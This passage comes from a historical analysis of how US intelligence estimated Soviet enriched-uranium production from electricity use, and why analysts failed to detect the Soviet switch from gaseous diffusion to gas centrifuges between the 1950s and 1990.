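Estimates could also be wrong because of Lesnoy, a site whose purpose Washington did not know when Reeves made his estimates. Bukharin lists it as a producer of HEU until the late 1950s, after which it assembled and dismantled warheads. Leaving it out would omit some real production, but including it would mean applying a diffusion plant's specific energy to a site that nobody had identified as one.

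Start dates affect the estimate of the stockpile but not of current output. The rough figure for the four working diffusion buildings at Seversk is 330 megawatts, or a little over 80 each. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, dating one building's start a year too early adds about 1.5 tonnes of HEU to the estimated stockpile, enough for 60 to 75 modern bombs. That is a serious error when the stockpile is small, but it stays at 1.5 tonnes as the stockpile grows, while the effect of an error in specific energy grows every year.

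Analysts pieced together the dates from published reports on new power lines, the defector's account of Seversk and the joint study of electricity supply from 1947 to 1957. Long afterwards, Podvig still found that most of the uncertainty about total Soviet separative work came from not knowing exactly when engineers modernised plants and upgraded equipment. He puts the uncertainty in that total at about ±5 percent, but he had a large body of historical data that Cold War analysts lacked.

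### The figures the agencies produced

In February 1954, five years before Reeves finished his work on the Urals, the agencies could barely attempt the calculation. They wrote that "only meager evidence is available" on isotope separation, and called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity "one of the most serious gaps" in their information on the Soviet programme. Uranium-235 production seemed to have lagged behind plutonium production, but they couldn't tell whether the Soviets had planned this or had technical problems.

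The agencies were better able to estimate plutonium production. They estimated that the Soviet reactors had run at a combined 900 to 1,200 megawatts of thermal power from early 1952 to the end of 1953, and expected 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts in 1957. The CIA's 1954 summary contains no such range for uranium-235. The agencies considered several courses the Soviets might have taken, all consistent with the evidence, and used an average value to calculate the weapons stockpile.

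They expressed the result as a number of one-megaton bombs, each equivalent to a million tons of TNT. By their estimate, the Soviets had enough uranium-235 for 12 at the end of 1953 and would have enough for 80 by mid-1957, if they used all of it for these bombs. These numbers were less exact than they look, because each depended on an average of scenarios and on an assumed weapon design.

The supply of bomb material affected how US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to fight. In a 1958 *National Intelligence Estimate*, later published by the State Department, they judged that the Soviet Union probably had enough nuclear weapons for a major attack by its long-range forces. They thought it probably lacked the material to also supply air defence and battlefield forces on a large scale, but expected that limit to ease between 1959 and 1963. A stockpile twice or half as large could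 have changed that judgement.

By 1961 the agencies were giving figures in kilograms. They had identified two diffusion plants and thought there was probably a third near Lake Baikal. They did not believe any other large plant was operating.

| Estimate | Date of the figure | Uranium-235 | How the agencies expressed the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | End of 1953 | 12 one-megaton weapons | An average of several possible programmes, with no range |
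| 1954 | Mid-1954 | 18 one-megaton weapons | As above |
| 1954 | Mid-1955 | 34 one-megaton weapons | As above |
| 1954 | Mid-1956 | 54 one-megaton weapons | As above |
| 1954 | Mid-1957 | 80 one-megaton weapons | As above |
| 1961 | Mid-1961 | 76,000 kg of weapon-grade equivalent | No range in the archive's summary |
| 1961 | Mid-1966 (forecast) | About 285,000 kg of weapon-grade equivalent | No range in the archive's summary |

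The CIA released the estimates of 1964 and 1965 in 1996 and that of 1961 in 1999, but withheld parts of them.

At 2,500 kWh per SWU and a tails assay of 0.3 percent, producing the 76 tonnes in the 1961 figures would take 36.7 billion kWh. Novouralsk would use that much in just over four years at the level Reeves estimated for 1959. The forecast adds 209 tonnes in five years, or about 42 tonnes a year. The diffusion plants would need some 2,300 megawatts around the clock to produce this, so the agencies were predicting a large expansion. At 5,000 kWh per SWU, the same forecast would require 4,600 megawatts.

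"Weapon-grade equivalent" expresses all of a country's enrichment as an amount of one product, whatever the plants actually made. Podvig estimates that by the end of 1987 the Soviet Union had used about 136 million of its 400 million SWU for purposes other than weapons, mostly to make fuel for submarines and for power stations at home and abroad. Counting the whole 400 million as bomb material would have overstated the amount available for weapons by about half.

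The distortion was much smaller in 1961. The first Soviet nuclear submarine had begun sea trials only in 1958, and the exports to Western Europe and most of the power reactors came in the 1970s or later.

### Why better power figures could not help much

In 1965 the agencies had reasonably accurate power figures, but their production estimates were still very uncertain because they were unsure how efficiently the plants used that power.

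If the 1,000-megawatt plant's specific energy could be anywhere from 2,500 to 5,000 kWh per SWU, its yearly output could be anywhere from 9.1 to 18.2 tonnes, even if the power figure were perfectly accurate. This twofold range in specific energy is about the difference between a barrier that delivers 70 percent of the theoretical gain and one that delivers 50 percent. The geometric mean of the output range is 12.8 tonnes, with a factor of √2, or 1.41, on either side.

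Now add Reeves's margin of 15 percent on the power. The two errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, once logarithms have turned factors into distances:

√((ln 1.41)² + (ln 1.15)²) = √(0.347² + 0.140²) = 0.374

This is a factor of 1.45, which makes the range 8.8 to 18.7 tonnes. With a 10 percent margin, the range would be 9.0 to 18.4 tonnes. In the worst case, with both errors at their limits and in the same direction, a 15 percent margin gives 7.7 to 20.9 tonnes.

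If the analysts had instead known the plant's specific energy exactly, at the middle value of about 3,500 kWh per SWU, a 15 percent margin on the power would have left a range of 11.2 to 14.8 tonnes. Once Reeves had finished, more work on the grid could have narrowed the estimate only slightly, while a reliable report on the barriers could have cut its range by more than half.

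## What did the Soviet Union build, and when did centrifuges take over?

Knowing more about the barriers would have helped US analysts only while Soviet plants still used them. A pilot centrifuge plant started at Novouralsk in 1957, and by 1971 centrifuges provided almost four-fifths of that site's capacity. The other sites switched later, and Angarsk, near Lake Baikal, had no centrifuges until 1990.

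### A short rotor

Soviet scientists worked on centrifuges before they turned to diffusion. Fritz Lange, a physicist who had fled Hitler's Germany, began experiments in 1940. Oleynikov (2000), a history of German scientists in the Soviet nuclear project, describes his machine as a steel cylinder 60 centimetres long with walls 5 millimetres thick. With its mountings it weighed almost a tonne. The Soviet programme dropped Lange's machine in favour of diffusion, which was known to work in the United States. Soviet spies had also obtained detailed information on the diffusion method.

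Centrifuge work resumed at the end of 1946 under Max Steenbeck, a German physicist working in the Soviet Union after the war. Gernot Zippe, who had come from a prisoner-of-war camp, ran the experiments. Steenbeck first proposed a thin-walled tube 10 metres long that would enrich uranium to weapon grade in a single step. The group later tested rotors only 25 centimetres long, with walls 0.15 millimetres thick. In March 1948 Moscow told Steenbeck it would close the project unless he separated uranium within a month. Two designs worked with ten days to spare.

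The main design choice was the rotor's length. A longer rotor does more separative work, but a long thin tube flexes as it spins, and at certain critical speeds the flexing resonates and can destroy it. A supercritical centrifuge passes through one or more of these speeds before reaching its working speed, so it needs careful balancing and damping. A subcritical centrifuge has a rotor short enough to keep its working speed below the first critical speed.

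The German design that went to the Elektrosila works in Leningrad in 1952 was supercritical, three metres long and made of nine sections. The engineers there found it impractical. Bukharin dates the breakthrough to early 1952, when Russian experts proposed a short subcritical machine that became the prototype for eight generations of Soviet and Russian centrifuges.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the Soviet centrifuge. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Viktor Sergeev, a designer at another Leningrad works, is considered the father of the gas centrifuge. *Zippe’s Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research by R. Scott Kemp that credits Steenbeck and Zippe with the main mechanical solutions. Zippe spent about two years in Leningrad working on short centrifuges with Soviet colleagues, so the design was probably joint work.

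According to Kemp, three fairly simple changes solved nearly all the mechanical problems that had defeated the Manhattan Project's centrifuges. The first was a needle bearing under the rotor. The second was the use of loose, weakly damped bearings, which let the rotor settle into spinning around its own centre of mass instead of vibrating as it would in a rigid mounting. The third was an electromagnetic drive, as in an electric motor.

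The 1952 Soviet design already had the magnetic top bearing and fixed scoops of later centrifuges, and its casing also served as a vacuum pump. A sleeve with spiral grooves fitted closely around the upper part of the rotor. Stray gas molecules bounced between sleeve and rotor until they reached the top, where an external system removed them.

Soviet planners judged that their machinery industry was best suited to making relatively simple, reliable products in large numbers, and the short centrifuge was such a product. But each machine did very little separative work. Podvig's figures for the pilot plant imply about 0.6 SWU a year per centrifuge, and he assumes about 1 SWU for the third generation and 1.4 for the fourth. Engineers achieved these gains by refining the rotor's shape and spinning it faster, which required stronger materials.

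### The first industrial plants

While the designers worked on centrifuges, the government built diffusion plants. The first one at Novouralsk, D-1, started up in 1948 with 6,200 diffusion machines, but at first it produced no enriched uranium. Moisture turned the uranium hexafluoride into a powder that stuck to the equipment, and workers had to replace nearly 5,000 leaky compressors. Even then the plant could enrich uranium only to 75 percent. An electromagnetic separator at Lesnoy, the site whose purpose puzzled the CIA, then enriched it to 90 percent.

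Podvig estimates D-1's capacity at about 0.01 million SWU a year. Larger plants with better machines brought Novouralsk to 0.9 million by the end of 1957, and upgrades doubled that by 1962. Better barriers contributed to the growth. Oleynikov writes that the first flat barriers worked at a pressure of 20 to 30 millimetres of mercury, while tubular ones developed by the German groups worked at up to 50. The higher pressure could raise a plant's capacity two to two and a half times if its compressors could handle it.

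Seversk began enriching uranium in July 1953 and had all six of its diffusion buildings running by 1961. Angarsk followed in October 1957. *Plant # 820*, a history in Science First Hand told largely by people who worked there, describes four diffusion buildings with a combined length of 4 kilometres, where the machines heated the air to more than 40 degrees. The plant had its own coal-fired power station of more than 1,000 megawatts and later a 500-kilovolt line from the Bratsk hydroelectric station.

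The four sites worked as one system. Novouralsk, Seversk and, later, Zelenogorsk made HEU. Angarsk never enriched uranium beyond 6.5 percent, and sent its product to other plants for further enrichment. Most of the separative work needed to make bomb material goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so Angarsk contributed more than one would expect from its 6.5 percent limit.

In October 1955 the government approved a pilot plant at Novouralsk with 2,435 centrifuges. It started in 1957 in D-1's former halls, with a capacity of about 1,500 SWU a year, enough for roughly 8 kilograms of 90 percent HEU. It was meant to test whether thousands of centrifuges could run together reliably. Bukharin says a first industrial unit followed, in part of a working diffusion building.

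The dates after that are less certain. *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers*, from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, says that the nuclear ministry's technical council decided in 1958 to switch to centrifuges. Bukharin dates the government's decision to build a large centrifuge plant at Novouralsk to 22 August 1960. Both dates could be right, because the council could have chosen the technology before the government approved a plant.

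The opening dates of the large plant are harder to reconcile. Bukharin says it opened in three phases from 1962 to 1964, while Podvig says the three phases ran from 1964 to 1966. The news agency TASS reports that Novouralsk has used centrifuges since 1962, but Rosatom dates the first commercial cascade to 1964. Bukharin relies on a newsletter from the Novouralsk plant and Podvig on a local history from 2009, and neither is clearly the better source.

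Podvig puts the large plant's capacity at 0.72 million SWU a year, so moving its start date by two years changes total output by about 1.4 million SWU. That is enough to produce 7.5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, a considerable amount in the mid-1960s, but less than half a percent of the separative work the Soviet Union had done by the end of 1987.

### Filling the diffusion halls

The large plant contained about 700,000 centrifuges. To fit them in, engineers stacked the machines in several layers for the first time. Short, light rotors made this practical, and stacking later let them put very large numbers of centrifuges into halls built for diffusion machines.

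Novouralsk closed three of its older diffusion plants in 1966 and 1967 and started replacing diffusion with centrifuges. Two of the buildings it used for centrifuges, the former D-1 and D-4 plants, had about 60,000 square metres of floor each. Podvig estimates that their combined capacity reached more than 2 million SWU a year. D-4 had provided about 0.1 million as a new diffusion plant, and perhaps 0.2 million after its upgrades. If the two buildings shared the new capacity equally, centrifuges increased D-4's capacity five to ten times on the same floor area.

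Two more centrifuge plants went into new buildings. By 1971, according to Podvig's figures, Novouralsk had 4.88 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity. All of its diffusion capacity, 1.3 million SWU a year, was in D-5, its last diffusion plant.

The figure of 4.88 million is uncertain because Podvig gives no separate source for it and assumes that fifth-generation machines were in place by 1971. Bukharin dates their mass deployment to 1971–1975, so Novouralsk may have reached that capacity a few years later. The new machines also had numerous failures in 1972. Still, even half of 4.88 million would have been nearly twice the site's remaining diffusion capacity.

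Zelenogorsk had both diffusion machines and centrifuges almost from the start. The first diffusion machines began work in October 1962, and centrifuges started up in June 1964 in building 901, officially the "chemical purification plant". Engineers expanded both over the rest of the decade, and by 1970 the site had about 1.95 million SWU a year of diffusion capacity and 1 million of centrifuge capacity.

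Seversk kept its original diffusion plant until 1973, when it began converting the buildings to centrifuges one at a time. It had finished two by about 1976 and a third by 1982. Zelenogorsk began replacing its diffusion machines and its oldest centrifuges in 1976. Angarsk waited longest, apparently because earthquakes in the area could wreck the fast-spinning rotors. Designers solved that problem in the late 1980s, and centrifuge installation began in 1990.

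The table shows capacity in millions of SWU a year, based on Podvig's plant histories. A question mark means the histories give no figure for that date.

| Site and technology | 1957 | 1962 | 1966 | 1971 | 1979 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk, diffusion | 0.9 | 1.8 | up to 1.8 | 1.3 | little or none | little or none |
| Novouralsk, centrifuges | 0.0015 | ? | 0.72 | 4.88 | about 9.5 | 9.5 to 11.9 |
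| Seversk, diffusion | ? | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | ? | about 0.4 |
| Seversk, centrifuges | none | none | none | none | ? | about 3.1 |
| Zelenogorsk, diffusion | none | ? | ? | 1.95 | about 1.3 | about 0.65 |
| Zelenogorsk, centrifuges | none | none | ? | 1.0 | ? | about 5.5 |
| Angarsk, diffusion | ? | ? | 1.3 to 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | below 2.6 |
| Angarsk, centrifuges | none | none | none | none | none | none |

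Some of these entries are inferences. Podvig gives totals for Seversk in 1982 and Zelenogorsk in 1983, and the table divides them according to how many diffusion buildings were still running. He also assumes that the diffusion machines at Zelenogorsk and Angarsk resembled those at the other sites. The overall level is plausible because Bukharin estimates a total of about 20 million SWU for the late 1980s, and the 1988 column adds up to about 19 to 24 million, depending mainly on Angarsk and Novouralsk.

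### Two technologies side by side

Centrifuges overtook diffusion at Novouralsk between 1967 and 1971, but took a little longer to do so across all four sites combined. The 1971 column totals about 5.9 million SWU a year for centrifuges and 7.15 million for diffusion, so centrifuges had 45 percent of the capacity. The expansion at Novouralsk that began in 1973 must have put them ahead overall within a few years.

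Diffusion capacity kept growing during the first years of the switch to centrifuges. In 1963 Novouralsk, Seversk and Angarsk had a combined diffusion capacity of about 4.4 million SWU a year, and Zelenogorsk had just started. By 1971 the total was 7.15 million, even though Novouralsk had closed three plants. Most of the growth came from the new buildings at Zelenogorsk and from Angarsk, which doubled its capacity by replacing or upgrading older machines.

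Diffusion and centrifuges ran together on an industrial scale for about 25 years, from the early or mid-1960s to around 1990. Zelenogorsk stopped its last diffusion machines in 1990, and by 1993 Seversk and Angarsk had none left in service. Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 percent of all Soviet separative work up to 1988, or roughly 280 million SWU, compared with 120 million from diffusion.

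Bukharin writes that demand for new weapons HEU began to decline in the mid-1960s, just as centrifuges were adding capacity, but the expansion continued. In 1968 the Soviet Union announced that it would enrich uranium for foreign customers. It signed a contract with France in 1971 and made the first delivery from Novouralsk in 1973. D-5's old diffusion buildings housed new centrifuges and the unit that transferred the enriched uranium into Western containers.

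### What happened to electricity use

Bukharin, citing a Russian technical paper published in 2000, reports that electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity grew two to three times, which gives the twenty- to thirtyfold fall in specific energy mentioned earlier. He does not give the starting year, but his growth factor fits the table if he was comparing the late 1980s with the diffusion plants at their peak, since 20 million is 2.8 times 7.15 million.

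Evidence from the start of the changeover also supports this. Gudin's *The First Stage of the USSR Atomic Project and Uranium Enrichment* quotes a history saying that the Novouralsk pilot plant showed in 1958 that centrifuges used at least twenty times less energy per unit of separation than diffusion. Science First Hand reports a smaller saving at Angarsk, where centrifuges cut energy consumption to one-tenth. If that refers to the whole plant, whose capacity fell from about 2.6 million SWU to 2 million by 1993, energy use per SWU fell only about eightfold. That estimate is rough, because one-tenth is a round number from a popular article and Angarsk kept adding centrifuges after 1993.

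The absolute figures are harder to establish than the ratio. Science First Hand puts the electricity demand of the Angarsk diffusion plant at 1,500 megawatts, or 13.1 billion kWh a year, which was about 4 percent of all Soviet electricity at the time. With Podvig's capacity figure for 1963, 1.3 million SWU, that works out to about 10,000 kWh per SWU. Even with the 1970 figure of 2.6 million SWU, it is about 5,000. Mature American plants needed about 2,500 kWh per SWU.

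Novouralsk shows a similar gap. The U-2 photographs implied a supply of roughly 900 megawatts in 1959, or 7.9 billion kWh a year. The site's capacity that year was between its 1957 level of 0.9 million SWU and its 1962 level of 1.8 million, so each SWU took between 4,400 and 8,800 kWh.

The power figures for the two sites come from unrelated sources, and both suggest that Soviet diffusion plants used about twice as much electricity per SWU as American ones, or more. This ratio could be too high if Podvig's early capacities are too low, and some of the power may have gone to other users or never been drawn. If diffusion took 5,000 kWh per SWU and centrifuges cut that by a factor of twenty to thirty, Soviet centrifuges would have used about 170 to 250 kWh per SWU, double the estimate based on 2,500 kWh for diffusion.

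Centrifuges had 79 percent of the enrichment capacity at Novouralsk in 1971. If they used one twenty-fifth as much electricity per SWU as diffusion machines, they drew about 13 percent of the site's electricity. If the diffusion machines were also no more efficient than in 1962, the site's total electricity use had fallen by only a sixth since then, while its capacity had more than tripled.

Centrifuges used about 3 percent of the four sites' combined electricity in 1971. Total consumption had probably risen since 1963 because of the new diffusion capacity, but by a smaller proportion than capacity if the upgraded machines at Angarsk were more efficient.

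Most of the tenfold fall in electricity use therefore came late. In 1988 diffusion had at most about a sixth of the enrichment capacity but still used around three-quarters of the electricity, even if Angarsk was down to half its former level. Consumption reached its new low only when the last diffusion buildings closed, between 1990 and 1993.

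## Why did US intelligence miss the switch to centrifuges?

US agencies considered whether the Soviet Union was enriching uranium with centrifuges and concluded that it probably wasn't, at least on a large scale. In their National Intelligence Estimate of July 1964, they wrote that the size of the Soviet diffusion complex "tends to indicate" that significant production "by the ultracentrifuge [gas centrifuge] and other methods is unlikely". Bukharin, who quotes the passage, points out that the Novouralsk pilot plant had started seven years earlier and that a far larger centrifuge plant had followed.

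### A large complex as evidence

The agencies seem to have reasoned that a country with a good centrifuge would not have built so much diffusion capacity. This was sensible given their evidence. Diffusion plants were very expensive, and the Soviet Union was still expanding its own. Zelenogorsk had started its first diffusion machines less than two years before. The agencies also saw no unexplained uranium, because they calculated Soviet production from the power reaching the diffusion plants.

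American experience supported the same conclusion. Krass, in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation*, describes diffusion as the only practical method in the years after the war. Centrifuges can make bomb material only when connected in a cascade, with gas piped from one machine to the next. In February 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), reported "no indication that anyone has successfully run even two interconnected centrifuges" (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, 2012). By then the Novouralsk pilot plant had been running thousands of centrifuges together for more than two years.

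The size of the complex was evidence against centrifuges only to the extent that having centrifuges would have made a country less likely to keep expanding diffusion. If an analyst starts with a one-in-four chance that the Soviet Union is producing uranium with centrifuges, and thinks this would make it only a third as likely to keep expanding diffusion, seeing the expansion cuts the odds from 1:3 to 1:9. That is a probability of 10 percent, which can fairly be called "unlikely". But if the country would have expanded diffusion anyway, the probability stays at 25 percent.

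The Soviet Union did expand diffusion anyway. It founded Zelenogorsk in 1956, before the pilot centrifuges had run, and approved the large centrifuge plant only in August 1960. An early centrifuge did about 1 SWU a year, so factories had to make hundreds of thousands of them to match one big diffusion plant. Until they had made that many, the weapons programme depended on diffusion.

The existing diffusion plants even gave the Soviet Union a reason to switch to centrifuges, because the more diffusion capacity a country had, the more electricity it could save by switching. These sites also already had the large halls, trained staff and guards that a centrifuge plant needed.

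The inference was also partly circular. Analysts judged the size of the diffusion complex by its buildings and power supply, so they would have counted a hall full of centrifuges as part of that complex, and therefore as evidence that the Soviets were not using centrifuges.

The judgement was roughly right for mid-1964. Bukharin's dates imply that the large plant at Novouralsk was complete and had about a seventh of Soviet enrichment capacity, while Podvig's imply that it was only starting the first of its three phases. Even so, a seventh of the capacity could produce 3.7 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 150 to 190 modern bombs. The reasoning also became less reliable over time, because the diffusion complex was still growing in the late 1960s while centrifuges were catching up with it.

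### Why the plants gave so little away

The large centrifuge plant at Novouralsk needed about 25 megawatts, assuming 300 kWh per SWU, a cautious figure for early centrifuges. That was a sixth of the margin of error in Reeves's estimate for the whole site. Doing the same work by diffusion, at the 5,000 kWh per SWU that Soviet plants seem to have used, would have added about 410 megawatts to the site's demand, which Reeves's method could have detected.

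Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so centrifuges also need far less cooling, which makes a plant easier to hide. As early as November 1945, the bomb project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, warned the security chief Lavrenti Beria that steam from the cooling towers of the planned plutonium complex would make it hard to hide, especially in winter. He urged Beria to move the site to a lake. Soviet accounts explain the switch by the electricity it saved, so easier concealment was probably a by-product.

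Many of the centrifuges went into buildings that American analysts had already identified as diffusion plants. Bukharin writes that by 1965 US intelligence had correctly located every Soviet centre producing bomb material. But it could not see what was happening inside them. He reproduces a satellite photograph of Zelenogorsk from 26 May 1970, when centrifuges provided about a third of the site's capacity, but the roofs showed no sign of them.

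The agencies also had no reliable source inside the enrichment plants. The three sites that received centrifuges before 1990 were all in closed cities, which did not appear on maps. Residents signed non-disclosure agreements, censors read their letters, and the authorities banned personal telephone calls to the outside world. Soldiers who had worked on the construction signed 25-year agreements. Messages between the plants and Moscow mostly travelled by landline and microwave link, which American listening stations found much harder to intercept than short-wave radio. In its annual report for 1967, the KGB listed Malyshev, a technician at an important nuclear ministry installation, among the citizens prosecuted for allegedly contacting foreigners to pass on secrets. Bukharin's account does not suggest that he or any of the others told the West about centrifuges.

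The sources the West did have came from the wrong time or place. The German scientists went home in the mid-1950s, before the industrial centrifuge plants existed. A defector described Seversk in 1958, but that site had no centrifuges until the 1970s.

### The patents Moscow did not contest

After Gernot Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, he patented a short centrifuge in the West. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered this plagiarism of a Soviet invention. In a 1991 book that Bukharin quotes, Sinev recalls that the heads of the nuclear programme learned of the patents and decided not to react. A protest would have suggested that the Soviet Union was working on centrifuges, and they preferred the West to believe that the country still relied on diffusion. According to Sinev, they had to leave the patents unchallenged to hide the industrial use of centrifuges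 for over 30 years.

Sinev had a stake in the story because he was defending the Soviet claim to the invention. Moscow might also have kept quiet without such a decision. Another participant complained that secrecy rules prevented the Soviet Union from patenting the design abroad. A government that couldn't publish its own design would have had trouble contesting someone else's.

In any case, Zippe had already told the Americans that Soviet laboratories had developed a centrifuge, so silence could hide only how much the Soviet government still valued the machine.

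### What Washington already knew

On 10 June 1955 the CIA issued a secret report on centrifuge work at Manfred von Ardenne's institute in Sinop, on the Black Sea. The source was a returned German prisoner of war named Kaiblinger, possibly a skilled machinist. He supplied a diagram of a centrifuge and the names of staff, including Zippe. But he had apparently worked there in the late 1940s, when progress was slow, and he repeated a German colleague's opinion that industry would never use the method. A reader in Washington could reasonably have concluded that the centrifuge work had failed.

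Zippe knew much more. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* recounts that he attended a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957 and was astonished at how far the West lagged behind his old team. The Soviets had not let him take notes, but he remembered the design. According to the National Security Archive's summary of research by R. Scott Kemp and Houston Wood, the AEC brought him to Washington early in 1957 for a full briefing. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia.

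This gave the Americans the Soviet centrifuge design but not the Soviet plans for using it. The government in Moscow approved the pilot plant in October 1955. Zippe had already stopped working on centrifuges by then if he served the usual two-year cooling-off period before going home.

Zippe's Soviet work was public by about 1960, when Time's article *Atoms at Retail* reported that he had built a gas centrifuge for the Soviet Union and that the AEC had hired him in 1958.

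The AEC also knew that a centrifuge plant would be easy to hide. In its February 1960 report, Union Carbide concluded that a small secret plant, able to supply a few bombs, "would not be too difficult" to build. The plant would need about 4 megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for diffusion, and would fit into a modest building that outsiders would struggle to detect, especially in an industrial country. The company thought that a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would need about five years to start producing HEU.

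By that timetable, a Soviet plant was overdue. Soviet engineers had chosen the short centrifuge in 1952, and the pilot plant started five years later. Nobody in Washington knew when they had made that choice, but Zippe's briefing showed that a working machine existed by the time he left.

Union Carbide soon showed that linking the machines was not very difficult either. It started a development project later in 1960 with at most 15 people. According to Kemp, within 15 months the team could make every component itself and had run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency. That was about two years before the agencies judged significant Soviet production unlikely.

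At a briefing in February 1960, AEC officials told the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments that a centrifuge plant could make 500 kilograms of HEU a year at fairly low cost, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015). The officials thought some 20 countries could master the technology.

### Why the knowledge did not reach the Soviet estimates

US officials were concerned with which new countries might get the bomb, which they called the "Nth power" problem. In August 1960, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a closed hearing on centrifuges. Members learned that Max Steenbeck, who was by then in East Germany, had helped the Soviet Union develop the machine. Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret it could be if the Russians already had it. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that it "isn't the Soviets we're worried about"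 and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina. Others at the hearing worried about China.

McCone was right for that purpose, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and a centrifuge would not make it a new nuclear power. But estimates of the Soviet stockpile depended on converting electricity use into enriched uranium, and centrifuges would invalidate that conversion. Nothing in Burr's summary of the hearing suggests that anyone raised this problem.

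The same division appears in 1964. In March, Union Carbide completed a new study of the Nth power problem (National Security Archive, 2022). Its review of centrifuge development abroad covered "foreign non-Communist countries". Four months later, the intelligence agencies issued their judgement on the Soviet Union. In November 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) wrote to the White House that its view of secret centrifuge plants had not changed.

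Secrecy inside the US government may have contributed. An AEC task force found that only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and over 500,000 for nuclear weapons. Burr does not say whether the analysts who estimated Soviet uranium production from electricity use were among the 495. The CIA attended the 1960 briefing, so its leaders knew the basic facts, but these analysts may not have known the details.

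American policy probably also shaped what analysts expected. In 1960 General Electric concluded that the United States could build a centrifuge plant within five years and produce uranium-235 at competitive prices. AEC staff proposed spending $2 million a year on development, but the commission apparently chose something closer to the smaller project its production division wanted. The United States kept using its large diffusion complex even though it had a promising centrifuge, and analysts may naturally have expected the Soviet Union to do the same.

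### Signs from outside

Novouralsk had two new centrifuge buildings by 1971. By Podvig's figures, they held about 2 million SWU a year of capacity, which would have required at least 600 megawatts with diffusion. Large new halls at an enrichment site with no matching power lines or cooling equipment should have looked odd. But a photo interpreter could have taken them for workshops or stores, or for replacements for the three diffusion plants that the site had closed in 1966 and 1967. Those closures would have freed some of the power that replacements needed.

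The factories that made the centrifuges were a more specific clue. Bukharin lists producers at Vladimir, Kovrov and probably Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod. The first large plant needed some 700,000 machines between 1960 and the middle of the decade, so the factories had to make well over 100,000 a year. Hardly any other programme would need so many thin-walled rotors, and one good report from a production line could have revealed the switch. But precision engineering works look much alike from the air. Bukharin doubts that the CIA in the 1960s knew of the factories in several cities, including Nizhny Novgorod, that made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Centrifuge factories would have been at least as hard to recognise.

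The Soviet Union's 1968 offer to enrich uranium for foreign customers was weak evidence that it had switched to centrifuges. A country with large diffusion plants and a falling need for bomb material would have had spare enrichment capacity to sell even without centrifuges.

The exports, which began in 1973, were stronger evidence. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union had supplied Western Europe with 40 million SWU by the end of 1988, an average of about 2.5 million a year. Diffusion plants would have needed between 700 and 1,400 megawatts of continuous power to do that work, depending on their efficiency. That is the output of a very large power station, yet the Soviet Union sold the enrichment cheaply.

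The low price was public knowledge. *Soviets' $200M nuclear business* (1977), a May article in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Joseph Nye, a State Department official. Nye said that Soviet plants had enriched two-thirds of the uranium then fuelling Western Europe's nuclear power stations, and that the Soviets simply charged less than the Americans. Senator John Glenn said the Soviet share of the market shocked him. The article does not mention how the Soviet plants enriched the uranium.

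Soviet sellers entered the American market in about 1986 at roughly half the US government's contract price, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a report on Soviet uranium imports (US General Accounting Office, 1992). Rosatom has since credited cheap centrifuge enrichment with getting the Soviet Union into the world market, and the price should at least have prompted analysts to ask whether diffusion could be that cheap. But the price was ambiguous evidence because the Soviet government set it. Moscow wanted foreign currency and could sell below cost, and American producers accused the Soviet sellers of dumping. Moscow also set the price of electricity, so its own officials may not have known what a SWU cost.

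The switch to centrifuges probably cut Novouralsk's electricity use by only about a sixth between 1962 and 1971. That was roughly the size of Reeves's margin of error, so analysts could have missed the drop even though they had studied the Urals grid closely. The larger drop came after 1973, when the site began dismantling its last diffusion plant, which had used about 740 megawatts, assuming 5,000 kWh per SWU.

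When the enrichment plants switched to centrifuges and used less electricity, other industry in the Urals could take the surplus, and photographs would show the same power stations and transmission lines as before. Changes in the cooling system might have been easier to spot. Even then, an analyst could have attributed a drop in power use to a cut in production, which was plausible because demand for weapons uranium was falling.

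### When did the West find out?

The Soviet Union's industrial use of centrifuges was public by 1989, when the Soviet export official Alexander Chernov discussed it at an industry meeting. The uranium trader NUEXCO carried his remarks in its trade monthly, which concluded that centrifuges probably explained the low Soviet prices. According to the General Accounting Office, NUEXCO's annual review for 1990 said that all four enrichment plants had centrifuges and that diffusion did only a few percent of the enrichment work. A Soviet nuclear ministry official also spoke openly of four centrifuge facilities in 1990.

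Kruglov writes in *Center 813 Producing 235U* that reminiscences about the German scientists' work appeared abroad much earlier, in the 1970s, when Soviet specialists could not publish freely. Those accounts could confirm that Soviet laboratories had developed centrifuges in the 1940s and 1950s, but the people who wrote them had left the Soviet Union long before the large plants opened.

It is not clear when US intelligence discovered the switch, but the evidence places the discovery between 1965 and 1989. In May 1965 the agencies were still discussing the efficiency of diffusion plants. Bukharin says only that the Soviet Union kept them from detecting the transition, and his article stops at 1970. The 30 years of concealment that Sinev describes, counted from the late 1950s, end at about the time of the public statements, but that is how long the Soviet government stayed officially silent.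 American analysts could have worked out the truth in the 1970s or 1980s and kept it classified.

Even then, the plants' capacity remained secret into 1992. NUEXCO estimated it at 10 million SWU a year or more for 1991, about half of what Bukharin later calculated.

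## How far off were the estimates, and in which direction?

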